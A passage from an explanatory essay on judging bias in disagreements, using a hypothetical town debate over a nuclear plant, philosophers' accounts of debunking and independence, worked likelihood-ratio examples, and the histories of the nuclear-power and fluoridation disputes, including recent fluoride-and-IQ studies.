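Johnson and the philosopher Louise Antony defend a rival account, on which biases are assumptions that let people reach one conclusion when the evidence fits several. If so, Clara and Ada must both have biases, because the records of other reactors don't settle what will happen with this one. Clara would have no complaint against Ada until she showed that Ada's assumptions were bad. Kelly replies that many typical cases of bias aren't best understood this way. For example, a judge who convicts someone despite clear proof of innocence isn't choosing between conclusions that fit the evidence equally well.

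Jonathan Matheson's objection bears more directly on Clara and Ada. Kelly holds that someone who is in fact unbiased can rely on that fact to conclude that the person who disagrees with them is biased. The objection is that this seems to assume what the other person disputes. Kelly answers that some reasoning of this kind is acceptable, and that people in a good position can be entitled to conclusions that people in a bad position are not. For example, someone who is awake can know there is a tree in the garden, even though a dreamer might feel just as sure.

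In *Disagreement, Skepticism, and Begging the Question*, Matheson (2024) finds problems with both answers and appeals to a thought experiment in which an evil demon deceives a person about everything but gives them experiences exactly like ours. Many philosophers think this person's beliefs are as reasonable as ours. If so, a biased person and an unbiased person who can't tell which of them is biased may also be equally reasonable. In *Bias Defended* (2024), Kelly still holds that the unbiased person is generally better placed to resist doubts raised by disagreement.

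Even if Kelly is right, Ada and Clara can't use his claim to find out which of them is unbiased. The philosopher Diego Machuca argues that people in real disputes usually know too little about their own reliability and their opponents' to settle the matter by trusting themselves. He recommends suspending judgement. That would end the mutual accusations, but the town would still have to decide about the plant.

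Psychologists have responded more warmly. Celniker and Ballantyne (2024), in *Psychological Reflections in the Philosopher's Mirror*, are largely enthusiastic and hope other psychologists will use Kelly's work, but they resist his idea of "emergent" biases, which he defends in his reply. Kelly also grants, in response to another critic, Daniel Greco, that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research.

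### What the two explanations recommend

If naive realism is the cause, Clara has reason to doubt her impression that Ada is biased. She should remember that her own view is also an interpretation, and judge herself as she judges others, by what she reads, cites and leaves out. Ross also favoured having each side state the other's position until the other side is satisfied. In Daily Nous' *Lessons on Disagreement from a Psychologist of Human Error*, Ross writes that the first attempts go badly, but that the two sides end up with more empathy for each other and fewer caricatures.

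If Kelly is right, Clara sometimes can't stop thinking Ada is biased without becoming less confident about the plant. But she can recognize that Ada has the same kind of reason to think her biased, and she needn't take Ada's accusation as a sign of bad faith. She also shouldn't treat Ada's supposed bias as new evidence against the plant. She inferred the bias from her own opinion, so she would be counting that opinion twice, much as Erin would by counting her prior twice.

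Both explanations imply that Clara won't find her own biases by looking inward, however honestly she does it. She could instead compare her past predictions with what happened, or ask Ada what she has left out.

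## Does a person's bias give a reason to reject their view?

Suppose Clara is right that Ada is biased about the nuclear plant because her father worked at a reactor. If Clara ignores Ada's case for the plant because of this bias, she makes what logic textbooks call an appeal to motive. They usually treat this as a fallacy, because wanting a conclusion doesn't make it false. But a juror can reasonably give little weight to an alibi from the defendant's mother, because the juror is judging testimony rather than an argument.

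### Arguments and testimony

Ada offers an argument that anyone can check by looking up the death rates for coal and nuclear power. If her figures are right, they support the plant just as strongly no matter who presents them.

When a utility's spokesman says that he has read the safety reports and the plant is safe, he is offering testimony. His listeners can judge only him, so his statement is only as reliable as he is.

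In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. He has a 50% chance of having swallowed the real pill, so he should be much less sure of his answer to an algebra problem. But someone else who can solve the same problem has hardly any reason to care which pill he took.

Most speeches at a public meeting mix the two. Few people in the hall can check how researchers estimated the deaths from coal smoke, so they take Ada's word for it, or her source's. Even if all her figures are true, Ada may have chosen the one comparison in ten that suits her. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, people who knew from the start which side they would argue used more of the information that helped their side. Ada's history is therefore a good reason to look for what she has left out, but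 not a reason to think her death rates are wrong. A listener who has checked those rates doesn't need to consider her father.

### What a biased person's word is worth

A likelihood ratio shows how much testimony should count. Suppose a spokeswoman for the reactor's manufacturer would call the reactor safe 95% of the time if it is safe and 90% of the time if it isn't. Her statement is then only 95/90, or about 1.06, times as likely if the reactor is safe as if it isn't.

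Now suppose an engineer at the same company would admit to a danger 30% of the time if there is one and 2% of the time if there isn't (perhaps because he misread a test). His admission is 15 times as probable if the reactor is dangerous as if it is safe.

A resident who initially puts the chance that the reactor is dangerous at 20% can imagine 100 such reactors, 20 dangerous and 80 safe. The spokeswoman would call 18 of the dangerous reactors and 76 of the safe ones safe, so 19% of the reactors she calls safe (18 of 94) would be dangerous. The engineer would admit to a danger in 6 of the dangerous reactors and, on average, 1.6 of the safe ones, so 79% of his warnings would be correct. The table also gives the results if either keeps quiet.

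| What happens | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spokeswoman calls it safe | 90% | 95% | 19% |
| Spokeswoman doesn't call it safe | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| Engineer admits a danger | 30% | 2% | 79% |
| Engineer doesn't admit a danger | 70% | 98% | 15% |

The spokeswoman's statement lowers the resident's estimate of the probability that the reactor is dangerous only from 20% to 19%. Opponents of the plant often treat such a statement as a bad sign because "they would say that", but the company would say the same about a safe reactor. The statement could be evidence of danger only if the company were more likely to praise a dangerous reactor than a safe one. That's possible, for example if it pays for publicity only when it has something to hide, but a resident would need some reason to believe it.

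The engineer also has a motive to protect the company, which is why his admission is such strong evidence. If the company had fired him last month, he might allege a danger 30% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. The ratio would be 1.5, and his warning would raise the resident's estimate only to 27%.

These percentages are invented, and nobody at the meeting knows the real ones. A supporter of the plant will probably think the spokeswoman is fairly honest, and an opponent will think she would say anything. To discount her claims properly, they need a reliable way to judge how biased she is.

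### Ballantyne on debunking

Debunking means setting aside what someone says on the grounds that they are biased. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks when people have good reason to debunk those who disagree with them. He defines a bias as a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable opinions on some question, so a biased person can still be right. He considers four ways of concluding that an opponent is biased.

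Clara might reason that she is right about the plant, that Ada is clever and well informed, and that only bias could explain Ada's mistake. Ballantyne calls this reasoning "dogmatic dismissal" and rejects it because it would let people dismiss anyone who disagrees with them, including those who know far more than they do.

She might instead point to evidence so strong that only a biased person could resist it. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen makes this argument about clever members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen the photographs from space. Ballantyne accepts that the argument sometimes works, but evidence on the questions people argue about is seldom that strong.

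Clara might also say that one of them must be biased and that she knows it isn't her. The philosopher Richard Fumerton defends a similar response. He admits that it makes him sound "like a bit of a jerk", but he thinks he has more self-knowledge than a great many other academics.

Ballantyne's answer draws on the bias blind spot. He compares Clara to a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair people's thinking without their noticing. The physiologist J. S. Haldane studied this condition by shutting colleagues in a steel chamber and pumping out the air. When two of them turned blue and could hardly stand, onlookers let some air back in, and the men's notes from that moment include the barely legible complaint "some bastard has turned tap". A pilot who might be in this state can't rule it out by rechecking her fuel calculations and finding that they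 look fine. She needs an oxygen detector, and Clara needs some equivalent.

Psychologists don't have a very good method for correcting bias. They often advise people to argue against their own first judgement, but Ballantyne cites research in which people who tried harder to do this often became more convinced that they had been right.

Finally, Clara could point to something known to bias people. In an example Ballantyne takes from Christensen, you leave a high-school music contest convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion. But if he also judges such contests for a living, and has trained himself not to favour his own students, his being the father is no longer enough reason to discount it.

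Ballantyne thinks this last method is the most promising but that people use it badly. They have only rough ideas about what biases people, and they sometimes overestimate how biased others are. They look for things that would distort an opponent's judgement and seldom for things that would correct it. Clara knows about Ada's father, but she hasn't asked whether Ada has ever changed her mind about a reactor. The same biasing factor may apply to the accuser. If Clara discounts Ada's view because Ada's family favoured nuclear power, and Clara's own parents marched against it, the method will, in Ballantyne's words, "explode in our hands".

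He concludes that people can debunk their opponents much less often than they would like, so they should hold some of their controversial opinions with less confidence. He still accepts debunking in easy cases, such as those of Aksel's father or climate researchers funded by the oil industry.

Mandel and colleagues later published results suggesting that question wording accounts for part of the blind spot, so Ballantyne may overstate how unfairly people compare themselves with others. His argument still holds, because it relies only on the weaker point that people can't rule out their own bias by looking inward. But it applies only to what he calls reports. If Ada has given an argument, Clara can check it without deciding whether either of them is biased.

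### Christensen's independence requirement

Clara's dogmatic dismissal is a mistake because she uses her opinion of the plant to discredit someone who disputes it. Christensen generalizes this into a principle he calls Independence. When people judge how much weight to give someone else's belief in deciding whether to change their own, they shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led them to their own belief.

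His standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total. They have done this often, and when they disagreed, a calculator showed each of them right equally often. This time one gets $43 and the other $45. The first can't reasonably say, "It's $43, so you must have slipped." She should become much less sure of $43, and about as ready to believe $45. If her friend had drunk a bottle of wine, she could give his answer less weight, because she can tell that he is drunk without doing the sum. The reason for discounting Aksel's father also doesn't depend on first settling the question in dispute.

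Conciliationists such as Christensen hold that people should change their opinions substantially when someone equally reliable disagrees. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that some versions of this view ignore the original evidence. Suppose two equally able people study the same evidence, which supports a 20% chance that some claim is true. One of them says 20% and the other says 80%. If both move to 50%, the person who read the evidence correctly has moved as far as the person who misread it. Kelly thinks a reasonable belief should depend on both the original evidence and the two opinions.

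Christensen replies that Independence covers only the response to the disagreement. The person who said 80% still has the original evidence, which gives him a reason to lower his estimate further. So the two needn't be equally rational at the end, even if they agree.

Lord, in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, attacks Independence more directly. Suppose you move into a flat where someone called Adams used to live, and letters for Adams keep arriving. A sorter at the post office believes that Adams still lives there. You should ignore her opinion because you live there and Adams doesn't, but under Independence you can't use that reason, since it is also what convinced you in the first place.

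A defender could say that you may discount the sorter because you have more evidence than she does, as long as you don't rely on the evidence itself. Lord finds this absurd. He imagines a referee who lets you say that you have more evidence but blows a whistle when you say what it is.

Lord thinks the principle fails even when limited to people with the same evidence. A philosophy teacher can mark a student's reading of a passage wrong by pointing to the sentence that refutes it, even though the student has read the same passage. Lord finds no uncontroversial counterexample to a still narrower version, limited to people who also regard each other as equally reliable, but he doubts that version too.

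Critics have generally fared better in this debate. *More Hope for Conciliationism*, which defends the view, acknowledges that its reception has been largely negative, and Christensen (2018) grants that the idea of independence is "problematic in several ways". But dismissing the friend who got $45 has not become an accepted position. Lord's clearest counterexamples involve someone with more evidence or skill than the other person, and neither friend in the restaurant has that advantage.

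So if Clara has read the builders' records and Ada hasn't, Clara can use them to decide how much weight to give Ada's opinion, though it would be better to show them to Ada. If Ada has also read them and understands them equally well, Clara needs a reason other than her own interpretation to discount Ada's.

Ada's ability might seem to make this harder because of a puzzle that Bjørn Hallsson pointed out and *A Bayesian Solution to Hallsson's Puzzle* addresses. A clever, knowledgeable opponent deserves to be taken seriously, but some research suggests that such people are more prone to motivated reasoning, which would be a reason to discount them. For numerical ability at least, the larger experiments mostly resolve this puzzle. They found that skilled people were more accurate than less skilled people and about as biased.

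### Alexander's case against bias arguments

Clara may think she should at least mention Ada's father at the meeting. Scott Alexander argues against this kind of remark in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). His main complaint is that anyone can find a bias to explain any opinion. People might support a moon colony because they grew up on science fiction, or oppose one because they distrust technology. He notes that a liberal could dismiss him as a well-off straight white man, and a conservative could dismiss him as an atheist psychiatrist from the San Francisco Bay Area.

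It's also hard to say which of two people is more biased. When a teacher and a plumber argue about cutting teachers' pay, the teacher has more at stake but also knows more about teaching. Alexander's most extreme example is King Edward arguing with a Jew about whether to expel the Jews from England. The Jew has far more at stake, and nobody should count that against him. In the town, the people who live beside the site have the strongest motive to oppose the plant, and probably know the river best. Alexander expects people to credit those most affected with special insight if they are allies, but to say they can't be objective if they are opponents.

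Even a correct accusation of bias may achieve nothing. Ada already knows where her father worked, so if Clara reminds her, Ada can only look at her opinion again, find that it still seems right, and perhaps reply that Clara may be biased too, because her parents went on marches.

Alexander allows some exceptions. He thinks pointing out a bias is fair if it gives people surprising new information, for example that a drug's manufacturer ran the study showing the drug works. It's also fair if the speaker can quantify the bias, as in his example of a field where 90% of the researchers are registered Democrats, or if a less biased source is available, such as tests of the same drug by independent laboratories.

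A less biased source is the most useful of these, because the listener can read it. New information about who paid for a study can change how much weight the resident should give it, just as the resident should give the engineer's warning less weight after learning that the company had sacked him. A count of party members is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows which way a profession probably leans but not how far the leaning has changed its findings. The bias in Ditto and colleagues' pooled experiments was real but modest.

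Alexander makes two more exceptions, for friends who trust each other and for people thinking about themselves. He suspects that he is biased against communism because many of the communists he met were nasty to him, so he looks for good communist books and arguments in case those experiences led him to miss evidence. This is consistent with Ballantyne's warning about introspection, because Alexander bases his suspicion on what happened to him rather than on whether he feels biased.

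### Holding a whole party's opinions

A person's opinions, taken together, can give some evidence that they are unreliable. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* lists nine American political claims, on abortion, carbon taxes, illegal immigration, gay marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, affirmative action, policing and business regulation. An opinion on one of these doesn't seem to commit a person to an opinion on most of the others. Yet in a survey of 406 people, those who thought illegal immigration was a serious problem tended to oppose additional gun control. The correlation was −.385, about as strong as the one between height and weight among male students.

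Joshi compares this with a physics exam. Physicists would mostly give the same answers because those answers are right, while everyone else's guesses would be scattered. In American politics, opinions form two clusters. If one party is right about all nine claims, the other is wrong about all nine, which is much worse than guessing. Someone answering nine yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get them all wrong about once in 500 attempts.

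One basic error can produce many wrong answers to related questions, as when an engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity miscalculates much of a landing. But it's hard to think of one error that would mislead people about guns, abortion and the minimum wage. Joshi finds it more plausible that both sides largely absorb their opinions from the people around them and the news they follow. Someone who confidently holds all of their party's opinions should therefore be less confident.

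Joshi considers several replies:

- **Members of the other party are less intelligent.** This would explain why they do no better than guessing, but not why they do worse. Joshi also finds no clear advantage for either side in the research.
- **Special interests have assembled a set of false opinions to win votes.** In a two-party system, both parties have the same reason to do this.
- **One principle explains all of a party's opinions.** Democrats might care more about helping the worst off, for example. But economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage helps the poorest people, so someone with that principle could oppose it. Joshi accepts that religion may connect opinions on abortion and gay marriage.
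- **The two sides have different moral instincts.** The psychologist Jonathan Haidt reports that conservatives respond more than liberals to loyalty, authority and sanctity. If these instincts lead people away from the truth, or towards it, one side could be wrong about many issues. Joshi thinks this is the best reply, but a partisan who uses it must show which instincts are the reliable ones.

Hedden argues in *The Rational Partisan* that Joshi has drawn the wrong conclusion from the clusters. If 100,000 people think for themselves and each has a 60% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly, then each has only a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of getting ten unrelated questions all right. But getting all ten right is still the most common result. About 600 people will do it, compared with about 400 who will give any particular set of answers with one mistake. Independent thinkers therefore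 form a cluster around the truth.

Now add some people who copy all their answers from a randomly chosen opinion leader, who also has a 60% chance of being right on each question. They form another cluster, and nobody in it does worse than chance at finding the truth. Someone who learns only that they are in one of these two clusters should think they have about a 50% chance of being right about everything, far more than 0.6%.

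Hedden admits that the model is probably unrealistic in many ways. The cluster around the truth may also be small or little known, so it need not be either of the big parties. If most people copy their opinions, both parties may consist mainly of followers.

The two philosophers disagree less about particular issues. In Hedden's model, people who learn that the clusters disagree on a question should become less confident of their own answer, dropping from 60% to about 50%, unless they have other evidence, such as studies of how a minimum wage affects jobs. Joshi similarly advises partisans to look for evidence that the other side has seen and they haven't.

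Joshi's argument is weaker for disputes over technology if a single attitude connects people's opinions. A resident who opposes nuclear power, genetically modified food and fluoridated water may be applying one rule, such as avoiding risks that are hard to reverse. The rule could be mistaken, but it would explain why she holds all three opinions. If she has no such rule and just agrees with her friends, she has more reason to doubt those opinions. In either case, the argument bears on how she forms opinions, not on whether a particular study of the plant is sound.

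### Who bothers to criticize

A campaign's critics can also give a misleading impression. Suppose a group in the town believes that warm water from the plant will kill the river's fish. If they are right, the matter is urgent, so they give up their evenings, raise money, pay a biologist and prepare an answer to every common objection. People who think the fish will be fine have no such reason to get involved. Most read one leaflet, are unconvinced and go back to their own concerns.

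The few who write to the newspaper against the group tend to have some other motive. Some dislike the campaigners, some enjoy mocking them, and some hope for work at the plant. A newcomer who compares the campaigners' careful leaflets with these rude, lazy letters may conclude that the campaigners are right.

But she would probably have seen the same letters even if the campaigners were wrong. Suppose the criticism would be this poor 80% of the time if the plant endangers the fish and 70% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.14, so a newcomer who started out 20% confident that it does should move only to about 22%.

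The more motivated side can be right. The scientists and campaigners who warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer cared much more about the issue than most of the people who dismissed the warning, and they were correct.

The gap in effort can close once a campaign threatens somebody's interests. If the council looks likely to block the plant, the utility will hire its own biologist, and the letters will become polite and well referenced. When climate policy threatened the profits of fossil fuel companies, some of them paid for polished criticism of climate science. In such cases, the quality of the writing is mainly evidence of who had money to spend.

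Weak criticism is better evidence that a claim is sound when capable people have had good reason to find a flaw and enough time to look. If the utility's biologist has spent two years on the campaigners' figures and can only complain about their tone, the figures are probably sound. If nobody competent has looked, the newcomer can still check whether a rude letter gives the right figure for the river's flow. The council could also pay an uninvolved biologist to spend a few weeks on the question, since residents who aren't worried about the fish are unlikely to do that for free.

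## What happened in the disputes over nuclear power, fluoridation, nanotechnology and modified food?

Nobody can yet check the claims of the town's four speakers against the outcome. For some older disputes over technology, evidence has accumulated for decades, so we can compare what each side argued at the time with what turned out to be true. In three of the four disputes below, the side that was mostly right used some bad arguments, and its opponents sometimes reasoned better. In the fourth, over nanotechnology, neither side has clearly been proved right.

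### Nuclear power

In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, warned that federal radiation limits would allow 16,000 extra cases of cancer a year in the United States. They soon raised the figure to 32,000. Victor Bond of Brookhaven National Laboratory replied that the correct figure was well below one. The sociologist Allan Mazur set out both calculations in *Disputes Between Experts* (1973). Each multiplies a risk by a dose and a population.

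| | Cancers per million people per millirem | Millirem per person per year | Population (millions) | Cancers per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gofman | 0.94 | 170 | 200 | 32,000 |
| Bond | 0.1 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.02 |

The answers differ by a factor of 1.6 million, mostly because Gofman used the average dose that the guideline permitted, while Bond used his estimate of the dose that people actually received. Gofman's figure was far too high as a forecast of cancers from nuclear plants, but it was a reasonable criticism of the guideline, since a limit ought to be safe if people reach it. In 1977 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a limit of 25 millirem a year on the dose that any member of the public could receive from the normal running of the nuclear fuel industry.

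The rest of the gap, a factor of about nine, came from a real scientific disagreement. Gofman assumed that radiation causes all forms of cancer, while Bond counted only leukaemia and thyroid cancer. The evidence on other cancers was thin. Researchers had found 17 lung cancers among atomic bomb survivors where they expected 9, and 6 breast cancers where they expected about 1.5. Bond called Gofman's assumption untenable, while Gofman and Tamplin called it a law. Mazur thought the data justified neither view. Later studies of the survivors confirmed that radiation raises the rates of breast, lung and many other cancers, so Gofman and Tamplin were right on this point.

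Supporters of nuclear power were right about the larger health question, because it has caused far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal. But some of them argued as Ben does. In December 1971, power companies advertised in *Time* magazine that no accident at an American utility's nuclear station had harmed public health in more than ten years. That record was too short to provide much evidence about rare but serious accidents.

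### The same arguments about fluoride

Mazur noticed that experts had argued in much the same way in the 1950s over adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. In both disputes, the question was whether something known to be dangerous in large doses is harmful in small ones. Many of the statements he collected would still make sense with "radiation" and "fluoridation" swapped.

| | Radiation | Fluoridation |
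|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | Fish concentrate radioactivity from the water, so people who eat them get a larger dose. | People who eat seafood and drink tea get more fluoride than officials assume. |
| **Opponents** | The public has to prove harm, when polluters should have to prove safety. | Those who add fluoride should have to prove that it is safe for everyone. |
| **Supporters** | Natural radiation has always surrounded us. | Common foods already contain fluoride. |
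| **Supporters** | The public has come to distrust science. | The public is suspicious of scientists. |

The most common device was to say that there was "no evidence" for the other side's claim. Gofman used it as a supporter of nuclear power and again twelve years later as a critic. He and Tamplin also challenged it. When a power company's spokesman said there was no evidence that a certain dose was harmful, they answered that this meant "no one has even looked".

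A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if somebody would probably have found evidence had the claim been true. In one of Mazur's examples, the physicist Robley Evans studied workers with radium in their bodies and found no cancers among the 183 with the lowest doses. He took this as support for a threshold, a dose below which radiation causes practically no cancer. Gofman and Tamplin thought that risk rises in a straight line from zero. Of 40 workers with a typical dose of 5.5 microcuries, 14 had cancer. If risk does rise in a straight line, the 80 workers with a hundredth of that dose would be expected to have 0.28 cases in total, and the other 103 almost none. Evans would therefore probably have found no cancers even without a threshold.

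Even if Gofman and Tamplin were right, there was about a 74% chance of seeing no cancers in the low-dose groups. If Evans was right, the chance was close to 100%. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.35, so the absence of cancers was almost no help in deciding which model was true. Gofman and Tamplin understood this better than those who cited the data against them.

### How the experts chose sides

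The data fitted both the straight-line model and the threshold model, and supporters of nuclear power were more likely than critics to believe in a threshold. Mazur doesn't think either group was lying. Experts had to use their judgment to decide which simplifying assumption to make and how far to trust a small study. Many of Gofman and Tamplin's opponents also used the straight-line model, but only as a cautious assumption for setting safety limits.

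The positions also hardened. Gofman and Tamplin first asked for limits ten times stricter. Within two years they were asking for no radioactive releases at all and a halt to new plants, and their estimate had grown to perhaps 100,000 cases of cancer and leukaemia a year. A supporter of nuclear power admitted that he had begun "resenting any criticism of nuclear power, without considering the merits of the criticism". Mazur thinks this normally happens to people in a bitter dispute.

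Mazur's later *Beliefs, Ideology, and Rhetoric* separates a person's alignment, their liking or dislike for a technology, from the reasons they give for it. If the reasons caused the alignment, they should have come first. In 1973 Mazur interviewed 30 leaders of the movement against nuclear power. They most often objected that nobody had shown that the emergency cooling system worked in a full-sized reactor. This problem had become public only within the previous two years, when most of them were already active. Supporters also adopted new reasons. By 1981 they most often argued that nuclear power reduced dependence on Arab oil, a point hardly anyone had made before the 1973 embargo.

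Mazur argues that people mostly pick up their alignments from friends, colleagues and public figures they respect. Two-thirds of the leaders had already been active environmentalists, and half of those said that other opponents of nuclear power had influenced them. He applies this to himself too. When he was a young engineer at a missile company, neither he nor anyone around him objected to building nuclear missiles. By 1969 he was a sociology professor and objected to them, as his new colleagues did.

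The order of events is good evidence that the leaders didn't join for the reasons they gave. It is weaker evidence that they reasoned badly, because someone who joined for one good reason can later find a better one. The worry about cooling systems was serious regardless of who raised it. But Mazur also found that people seldom switched sides. Opponents said the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania proved how close a disaster could come, while supporters said it proved the safety system worked, since nobody had died.

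Public opinion has moved much more than the activists did. The Pew Research Center found that 43% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants in 2020 and 59% did in 2025, when support was 69% among Republicans and 52% among Democrats. Gallup, which asks a slightly different question, found 61% in favour in 2025, one point below its record high. The safety record of reactors hardly changed in those five years, so concern about climate change and electricity supply may explain the rise better. If so, supporters again have new reasons for an old position.

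### Fluoridation

In 1945 the US Public Health Service began supporting a ten-year trial of fluoridation in a few cities. In 1950, halfway through, it recommended fluoride for the whole country. Conservative groups in Wisconsin protested that fluoride was a rat poison and that adding it to water was a step towards socialism. Intellectuals came to see opponents as cranks, like the mad general in the film *Dr. Strangelove* who thinks fluoridation is a communist plot. Mazur (2001), in *Looking Back at Fluoridation*, finds this picture exaggerated. The opponents included respectable scientists and physicians, and he thinks the Public Health Service was "reckless" by modern standards to promote fluoridation on so little evidence about long-term safety.

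Fluoride does prevent cavities, although the early estimates of a 50 to 70% reduction had fallen to between 8 and 37% among adolescents by the 1980s, probably because people were also getting fluoride from toothpaste and processed food. But some of the early evidence was poor. In 1938 the dental researcher H. Trendley Dean compared children in two groups of towns and found that 26% had no cavities where the water contained little fluoride, against 49% where it contained more. Frederick Exner, a physician who opposed fluoridation, listed the six towns separately:

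| Town | Fluoride (parts per million) | Children examined | Free of cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pueblo | 0.6 | 49 | 37% |
| Junction City | 0.7 | 30 | 26% |
| East Moline | 1.5 | 35 | 11% |
| Monmouth | 1.7 | 29 | 55% |
| Galesburg | 1.8 | 39 | 56% |
| Colorado Springs | 2.5 | 54 | 41% |

Within each of Dean's groups, the first three towns and the last three, the town with the most fluoride had the worst teeth. The share of children without cavities was 11% in East Moline and 55% in Monmouth, though their water was nearly the same. Something other than fluoride must have differed between these towns. Exner was right that the data didn't establish Dean's conclusion, even though the conclusion was true. In 1970, a supporter of fluoridation was still presenting the same data in two groups.

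The opponents also made plenty of mistakes. Alfred Taylor, whose mice developed tumours earlier when they drank fluoridated water, dismissed a study that contradicted his because its control group had only 31 mice, although his own control groups were smaller. John Yiamouyiannis claimed that fluoridated American cities had more deaths from cancer, but he hadn't adjusted properly for age, and older populations have more cancer anyway. He was still saying in 1999 that fluoride "definitely" causes cancer. Supporters answered worries about long-term exposure with the true but irrelevant point that a lethal dose would take 400 gallons at one sitting.

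Social scientists treated opposition to fluoridation as a symptom, and some called it an "anti-scientific attitude". Critics of radiation limits got a respectful hearing, though their arguments were nearly interchangeable with Exner's against fluoridation. Mazur suggests that academics linked fluoridation's opponents with Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-communist campaign, which they detested. In 1973 he also conceded that the argument about radiation might have been stronger.

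### Fluoride and IQ

The opponents' worries about fluoride's effect on the brain turned out to deserve more serious consideration. The US National Toxicology Program's *NTP Monograph on the State of the Science Concerning Fluoride Exposure* (2024) reviewed 72 studies of fluoride and children's IQ. It rated 19 of them high quality, and 18 of those found lower IQ in children with higher exposure. The monograph concluded with "moderate confidence" that exposures equivalent to drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre are associated with lower IQ in children.

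American towns that add fluoride to their water aim for 0.7 milligrams per litre. The monograph doesn't address whether this level has a measurable effect on IQ. *Fluoride Exposure*, a summary by the National Toxicology Program, says there were not enough data to tell and warns that an association doesn't prove that fluoride caused the difference in IQ. None of the IQ studies took place in the United States. But the finding matters directly to about 1.9 million Americans whose community water naturally contains 1.5 milligrams per litre or more.

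Taylor, Eftim and colleagues (2025), in *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores*, pooled 74 studies and rated 52 of them as having a high risk of bias. They also looked separately at studies with low exposures. The estimates below are in standard deviations, each usually equal to 15 IQ points. A negative number means that IQ was lower with more fluoride.

| Exposure under 1.5 mg per litre | Studies | Children | Estimate (95% interval) |
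|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoride in water, all studies | 7 | 2,832 | 0.05 (−0.36 to 0.45) |
| Fluoride in water, low risk of bias | 3 | 879 | −0.32 (−0.91 to 0.26) |
| Fluoride in urine, all studies | 5 | 4,219 | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.003) |

A supporter of fluoridation can point to the first row and an opponent to the second. Taylor and colleagues write that the association in the second row "remained inverse", but its interval runs from a large loss to a moderate gain, so it could easily be due to chance. The first interval is also wide, so it doesn't show that fluoride is harmless at this level. The estimate from urine is small, and its interval only just excludes zero. Urine reflects fluoride from every source, including toothpaste and tea, so 1.5 milligrams in urine is not the same exposure as 1.5 in water.

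The Hospitalist (2025) reported that two editorials in the same journal interpreted these results very differently. Steven Levy, a dental researcher, wrote one of them. In a passage quoted in *New study reignites debate over fluoride and IQ*, he complained that readers could not tell which of the better studies the low-exposure results were based on. The researchers defended their work in *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* (2025).

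The fluoridation dispute resembles the one over radiation, because where data are missing, each side assumes a dose-response curve that suits it. The California Dental Association's *National Toxicology Program releases systematic review on fluoride exposure* compares fluoride to vitamins, which harm people only above a threshold, and concludes that the federal findings "reaffirm" the safety of fluoridated water. The findings can't do that, because the programme didn't assess the safety of fluoridated water. Many opponents make the reverse mistake by treating a finding about 1.5 milligrams as proof of harm at 0.7. Their best, more modest argument is that regulators often want a tenfold margin between the lowest dose that seems harmful and the dose they allow, and 0.7 is about half of 1.5.

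Better American evidence arrived in April 2026. In *Municipal water fluoridation, adolescent IQ, and cognition across the life course*, Warren, Rumore and colleagues (2026) studied 10,317 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957 and found no link between fluoridated water and either IQ in adolescence or thinking skills in old age. In 2025, the same team had found slightly better test scores among exposed children in a national sample, according to ScienceAlert's *No evidence fluoride in drinking water harms IQ, finds decades-long study*.

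This is the most relevant evidence so far for water at American fluoride levels, but it is weakest on early exposure. DrBicuspid's *Water fluoridation may not hurt IQ* explains that the researchers counted people as exposed from birth only if their county had naturally high fluoride, and otherwise from when their town began adding it. Most of the class of 1957 were born around 1939, and American cities first added fluoride in 1945, so hardly anyone in the class drank artificially fluoridated water as a baby. Some of the newer North American studies that worry opponents concern exposure before birth. Psychiatric News' *U.S. levels of water fluoridation not linked with lower IQ* notes that the researchers also lacked data on other sources of fluoride.

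Fluoridation policy has changed faster than the evidence. Utah and Florida have banned fluoridation, although Medical Brief reports that more than 70% of Americans on public water systems still receive fluoridated water. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said in 2025 that he planned to end the federal recommendation, citing a review of exposures about twice the American level, according to ABC News (2026). The EPA is reassessing fluoride's toxicity and has released a protocol for the work, according to Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*. In several states, bills to restrict fluoridation have stalled or become weaker. Terrell (2026), in *Bills to Remove Fluoride From Water Getting Watered Down*, a conservative magazine article sympathetic to the bills, blames well-organized dental and public health groups.

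The courts haven't settled the science either. In 2024 a federal judge, Edward Chen, ruled that fluoridation at 0.7 milligrams per liter posed an unreasonable risk. The Ninth Circuit threw out his ruling in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) because he had insisted on waiting for evidence that both parties had agreed to do without. Chen must now decide again using only the record of the first trial, without the finished monograph. E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* points out that the appeal judges didn't address the science, so supporters of fluoridation can't count the decision as evidence of safety.

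### Nanotechnology

By the time people argue about a reactor or their water supply, most have heard from both sides. In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues published an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. They asked about 1,800 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about it, whether its benefits outweighed its risks. Some answered straight away, and others first read two short paragraphs, one about possible benefits and one about possible risks.

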